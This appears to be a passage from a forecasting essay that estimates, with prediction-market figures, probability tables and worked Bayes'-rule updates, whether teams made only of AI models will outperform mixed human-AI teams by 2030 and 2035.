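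General forecasts of AI progress help estimate how able the models will be, which is one part of the question. In March 2026, Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* gave a 60% chance that this would happen before 2030 and a 69% chance that it would happen before 2035. To count, the AI must do the whole job, including brainstorming with colleagues, better than an average researcher who doesn't use AI. Only 44 people had traded in the market, so these probabilities are rough.

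Suppose model-only teams have a 75% chance of leading if AI has reached this level and a 40% chance if it hasn't. The two dates then give

2030: 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.61

2035: 0.69 × 0.75 + 0.31 × 0.40 ≈ 0.64

Moving the date from 2030 to 2035 adds only 3 points, because traders in the market expect most of the progress to happen before 2030 or well after 2035. The rest of the difference between the two dates has to come from changes in how models work together. A lower figure for 2030 makes sense because joint training is new and its benefits with unfamiliar partners are still uncertain. The estimates below are judgements too, and they assume that a suitable test exists at each date.

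| Claim | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Output reading, with both copies and rival models | 55% | 65% |
| Output reading, with copies only | 65% | 75% |
| Output reading, with rival models only | 60% | 70% |
| Output reading, programming only | 70% | 80% |
| Output reading, work that depends on one person's preferences | 30% | 40% |
| Partner reading, with rival models | 20% | 25% |
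| Partner reading, with copies | 35% | 40% |

The claim about both copies and rival models can't be more likely than the claim about either one alone, since it requires both to be true. The gap between copies and rivals is small for the output reading because a strong rival model still adds its own ability to the team. The gap is larger for the partner reading, where shared habits matter more.

Rival models can fail to work together because of miscoordination or conflict. Hammond (2025) draws this distinction in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* and uses driving to illustrate how agents that haven't practised together can miscoordinate. Two cars can misread each other at a junction even when both are trying to avoid a crash. Conflict arises when agents have different goals, as the travel company's and the hotel's agents do. The resolution statements use shared tasks, so they mostly test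 for miscoordination. In everyday business, conflict could make rival models look like worse partners than the tests suggest. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an open system can't rely on every agent having instructions to be helpful, and proposes changing the rules of the interaction so that agents benefit from cooperating.

Programming gets a higher estimate because software can check much of the work, which gives AI developers a clear reward for training and lets agents find many of their own mistakes. Models are also improving quickly at programming. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, put his median date for full automation of coding in the early 2030s. Until then, programmers may still know things about a project that improve a mixed team's code.

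Work that depends on preferences is harder for model-only teams. If a family wants a new kitchen, only the family can say whether it would rather have a bigger table or more cupboards. A model-only team can't ask halfway through the job, so it has to rely on the original request and any records it has. By 2035 it could guess well if it has years of the family's messages and purchases, but the family may not know what it wants until it sees a first design. Experts score the results under the output statement, so jobs like this count for less in the general claim than they do in ordinary life.

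### What to watch before 2030

Results from the next few years should change these estimates, some of them by a lot. The most useful would come from experiments that separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing. Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system that organises groups of models with market-inspired rules. The researchers plan to compare a larger group of agents with a stronger model and with more computing per problem, all on the same budget. If the group performs best, better organisation can make up for some of the losses that pairs showed in CooperBench.

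Another development to follow is whether leading models stop reasoning in human language. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* had 22 traders and put the chance at 70% by the end of 2030. "Neuralese" means reasoning that people can't follow, for example because it consists of numbers instead of words. A model could reason this way and still write to its partners in English, so the change alone wouldn't show that models had a better way to communicate with each other. Regular exchange of internal states between different companies' models would be stronger evidence.

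| Observation before 2030 | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| Pairs of rival models match or beat one model on large programming jobs with the same computing budget | Raises the output reading. Continued losses lower it |
| Experienced people who have practised with a model regularly beat its solo score | Lowers the output reading |
| One model completes nearly every task in the usual tests | Lowers the chance of a 5-point lead, because people can leave the work to the model |
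| Models lose more with people than with equally able rival models | Raises the partner reading sharply. Equal losses lower it |
| Developers train their models with rival companies' models | Raises both readings |
| Developers train their models with real people or good imitations of them | Lowers the partner reading |
| Leading models from one company regularly exchange internal states | Raises the output reading for copies, but hardly for rivals |

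Bayes' rule shows how far one of these results should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the partner reading a 25% chance, and then a careful study in 2028 finds that models lose at least 5 points more with people than with equally able rival models. The forecaster thinks such a result had a 60% chance of appearing if the partner reading will be true in 2035. If the reading will be false, the chance was 15%, because the study could have got the result by luck or from an unusual set of tasks, or the gap could close by 2035. The new probability is

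P(true | result) = (0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.15) ≈ 0.57

If the study had found no such gap, the same assumptions would give

P(true | no gap) = (0.25 × 0.40) / (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.85) ≈ 0.14

The result is four times as likely if the partner reading is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by four, from 1 to 3 (25%) to 4 to 3 (about 57%). A second, fully independent study with the same finding would multiply the odds by four again, raising the probability to about 84%. If the second study used the same models and similar tasks, its finding might be only 1.5 times as likely if the reading is true, and the probability would rise from 57% to 67%.

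An impressive example of agents working together should change the forecast much less, because someone will probably publish one whether or not the partner reading is true. If the chance of that is 95% when the reading is true and 90% when it is false, seeing an example raises a 25% forecast only to 26%. Ngo's prediction was about examples of this kind, so its apparent success hardly changes the forecast for the 2030s.
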